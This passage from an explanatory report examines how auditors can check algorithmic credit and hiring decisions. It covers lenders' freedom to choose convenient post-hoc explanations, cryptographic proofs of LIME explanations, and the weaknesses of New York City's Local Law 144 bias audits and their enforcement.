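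The second approach is more useful to an auditor because it does not rely on the developer's description. Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the form, so nobody knows whether different assessors would give the same system the same rating.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Lenders have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a bank might emphasise factors that place responsibility on the applicant, such as her income, and play down those that reveal an illegal pattern. A company that sells credit scores answers mainly to the banks that buy them, not to the people it scores.

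The audited organisation often also chooses the method, the reference and the sample of cases, so it can influence the result without stating anything false. The small lender can make any of the four defects rank first by choosing the reference from the 13 profiles it approves, and it can hide the archiving error by supplying only refusals. Worse, an organisation can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

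Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations generated after a decision are therefore unsuitable for disputes. Their premises are roughly these:

1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves those purposes.
2. When an applicant wants to challenge a refusal, her interests and the bank's conflict. The bank gains from an explanation that she cannot dispute.
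3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The explanation depends on the method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and often the reference data, and there may be no principled way to choose among them.
4. The bank can therefore select a plausible explanation that suits it, and an outsider will struggle to show that it is wrong.
5. To check that an explanation relates to the decisions at all, an examiner must be able to query the system. An examiner who can do that should test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

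They conclude that such explanations are useful for debugging and research, where everyone wants the same thing, but trivial or harmful when interests conflict.

Their experiments support the claim that the bank has a lot of choice. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for the same case. They also show a breast cancer classifier whose SHAP values looked much like those of a classifier trained on random labels, but this is a visual comparison of selected cases, so it does not show how often this happens.

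An outsider can dispute some explanations even when a decision has no single true reason. The small lender's refusal has no single true reason, but the applicant would have scored 5.5 with lower utilisation, and a letter that denied this would be false. Much of the ambiguity comes from leaving the question open. If a regulator fixes the question, method and reference in advance, the bank loses most of its freedom to choose a convenient answer. It can still choose between two equally accurate models, but it must then use the chosen model to make its decisions, and an auditor can test those decisions.

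Explanations also regain some value when the auditor has direct access to the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they want the examiner to design and run them. They therefore object mainly to explanations that an interested party controls. An auditor who computes an attribution can use it to decide which inputs to test first, even if it is not conclusive by itself.

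An auditor also sometimes has to check the bank's explanation, because US law requires refusal notices to give accurate reasons. The auditor would query the model and compare the results with what the bank told the applicant.

Bordt and colleagues add that if the law demands strong explanations, organisations may have to use simple models that people can interpret directly. They expected such models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

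### Taking the choice away

According to Bauer and colleagues, the Regional Court of Bayreuth in Germany ordered a credit bureau in 2025 to disclose how it had weighted each piece of data and what the score would have been without each one.

For the small lender's applicant, the answers would identify H and U as the two entries that would each have reversed the refusal, and anyone who can query the model could verify those answers. The order still leaves some room for choice, because a model usually needs some value in place of a missing entry. Answers to the court's question would also not show the joint importance of H and U under the model that adds 4 points for either.

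Researchers can also test explanation tools before a dispute arises, for instance by changing the inputs a tool has identified and measuring how much the predicted risk of default changes. A large change would be evidence against the view that complex credit models cannot be explained, but it would show only what the tools can do when used by people who have no refusal to defend. A lender defending a refusal could still choose a reference that suits its case. In the simulated credit files discussed earlier, changing the reference was enough to change the leading reason for many applicants.

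Bauer and colleagues would give the choice to an intermediary that holds the model, the training data and the documentation. Applicants would receive reports on the decisions about them, and regulators would receive reports on the whole system, including its performance for different demographic groups. Secure storage and tamper-evident logs would preserve the evidence. The intermediary would also help with trade secrets, which courts and data protection authorities otherwise have to weigh without much technical expertise.

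The proposal addresses the right problem, since someone other than the lender would select the method and reference. But it is untested, and Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with pilot programmes. They also recognise that an intermediary paid by the companies it examines would have its own conflict of interest, and that handing over training data creates privacy and security risks. The intermediary would also have to verify that the model it holds is the one the lender uses.

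### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Cryptography can let an auditor check this without the lender handing over the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string that fixes a set of numbers without revealing them, so the lender cannot later substitute others. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on hidden numbers is correct without revealing anything else about them.

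The lender first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's structure is public, and the settings of the explanation method can be public or committed. For each applicant, the lender returns a prediction, an explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the committed model produced both the prediction and the explanation, and that the software ran the method correctly.

The method, LIME, fits a linear model to the scores of random variations of the applicant's record. A lender that could choose those variations could influence the explanation. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number, the applicant's software supplies another, and the two numbers determine the variations.

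Fitting the linear model inside a proof would be slow, so the lender submits a finished solution and proves that it is nearly the best one. If w is the solution, l(w) is the quantity that LIME tries to make as small as possible. The lender also supplies numbers u and v from which anyone can calculate a lower limit, g(u, v), that no solution can beat. The proof then has to show only that

$$l(w) - g(u, v) \le \varepsilon$$

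so w is within a small tolerance ε of the best possible solution.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, two of them about credit, using a server with 64 processors.

| | Standard LIME | A version that explains the nearest point with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

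These figures are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units each. Converting the weights to a form that the proof software accepts reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. At 1.17 minutes per proof, the small lender could prove the explanations for 200 refusals in about four hours. A payment system that makes 50,000 decisions a day would need about 975 hours to prove each day's explanations one at a time. Larger models would probably take longer.

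Other methods may become provable too. *ZK-Value* (2026) describes proofs for a Shapley-based calculation, but the calculation measures the value of the data used to build a model and does not explain decisions about people.

A proof of this kind would settle much of the first and third rows of the auditor's table, but only if everyone received the same commitment. Otherwise, a lender could commit to a different model for each applicant. Someone also has to check that the lender acted on the proved prediction and did not refuse the applicant under a knockout rule.

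Even then, a correct calculation does not show that the lender had a good reason. The small lender could commit to its table of random scores, encoded as a decision tree, and validly prove that it had explained every score correctly. The proof would also be valid if the card company had misreported the applicant's utilisation, or if the model discriminated. Yadav and colleagues present verification as one of several requirements, along with faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation.

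### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) has required employers in the city to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion software every year for differences in outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the software. These audits do not examine why the software rejected anyone, so they cover only a small part of what an auditor needs.

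The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this threshold is only a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that finding a disparity creates no legal obligation.

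The rules also leave much of the auditor's work undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify whether an auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process, or how to get access to the algorithm.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because it does not cover all such software and employers decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance" (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

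Many of the published audits would fail the auditor's basic checks. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of audits or the type of job in 62%. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit on one employer's website might include few or none of that employer's decisions.

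The law permits invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In a large enough sample, random scores put about half of every group above the median, so all the impact ratios come out close to 1 and even a discriminatory tool could easily pass the audit.

Missing data weakens the audits that used real applicants. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported that they lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If x applicants are of unknown group, and all of them might belong to group a, the group's selection rate lies between two limits:

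$$\frac{a_{\text{selected}}}{a_{\text{applied}} + x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{a_{\text{selected}} + x}{a_{\text{applied}} + x}$$

If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example above, the rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2.

In the published figures, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Where Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Some employers and vendors drew conclusions that the data could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but did not publish the number of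 applicants in each group.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

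One difficulty is that the department mostly sees what employers choose to disclose. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who do not know that software screened them are unlikely to complain.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts the bias audits that the law requires, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive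 enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but those audits could still use random scores or omit the tool's version. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive, a version number for each tool, and the preservation of old audits. Some employers currently overwrite their previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address.
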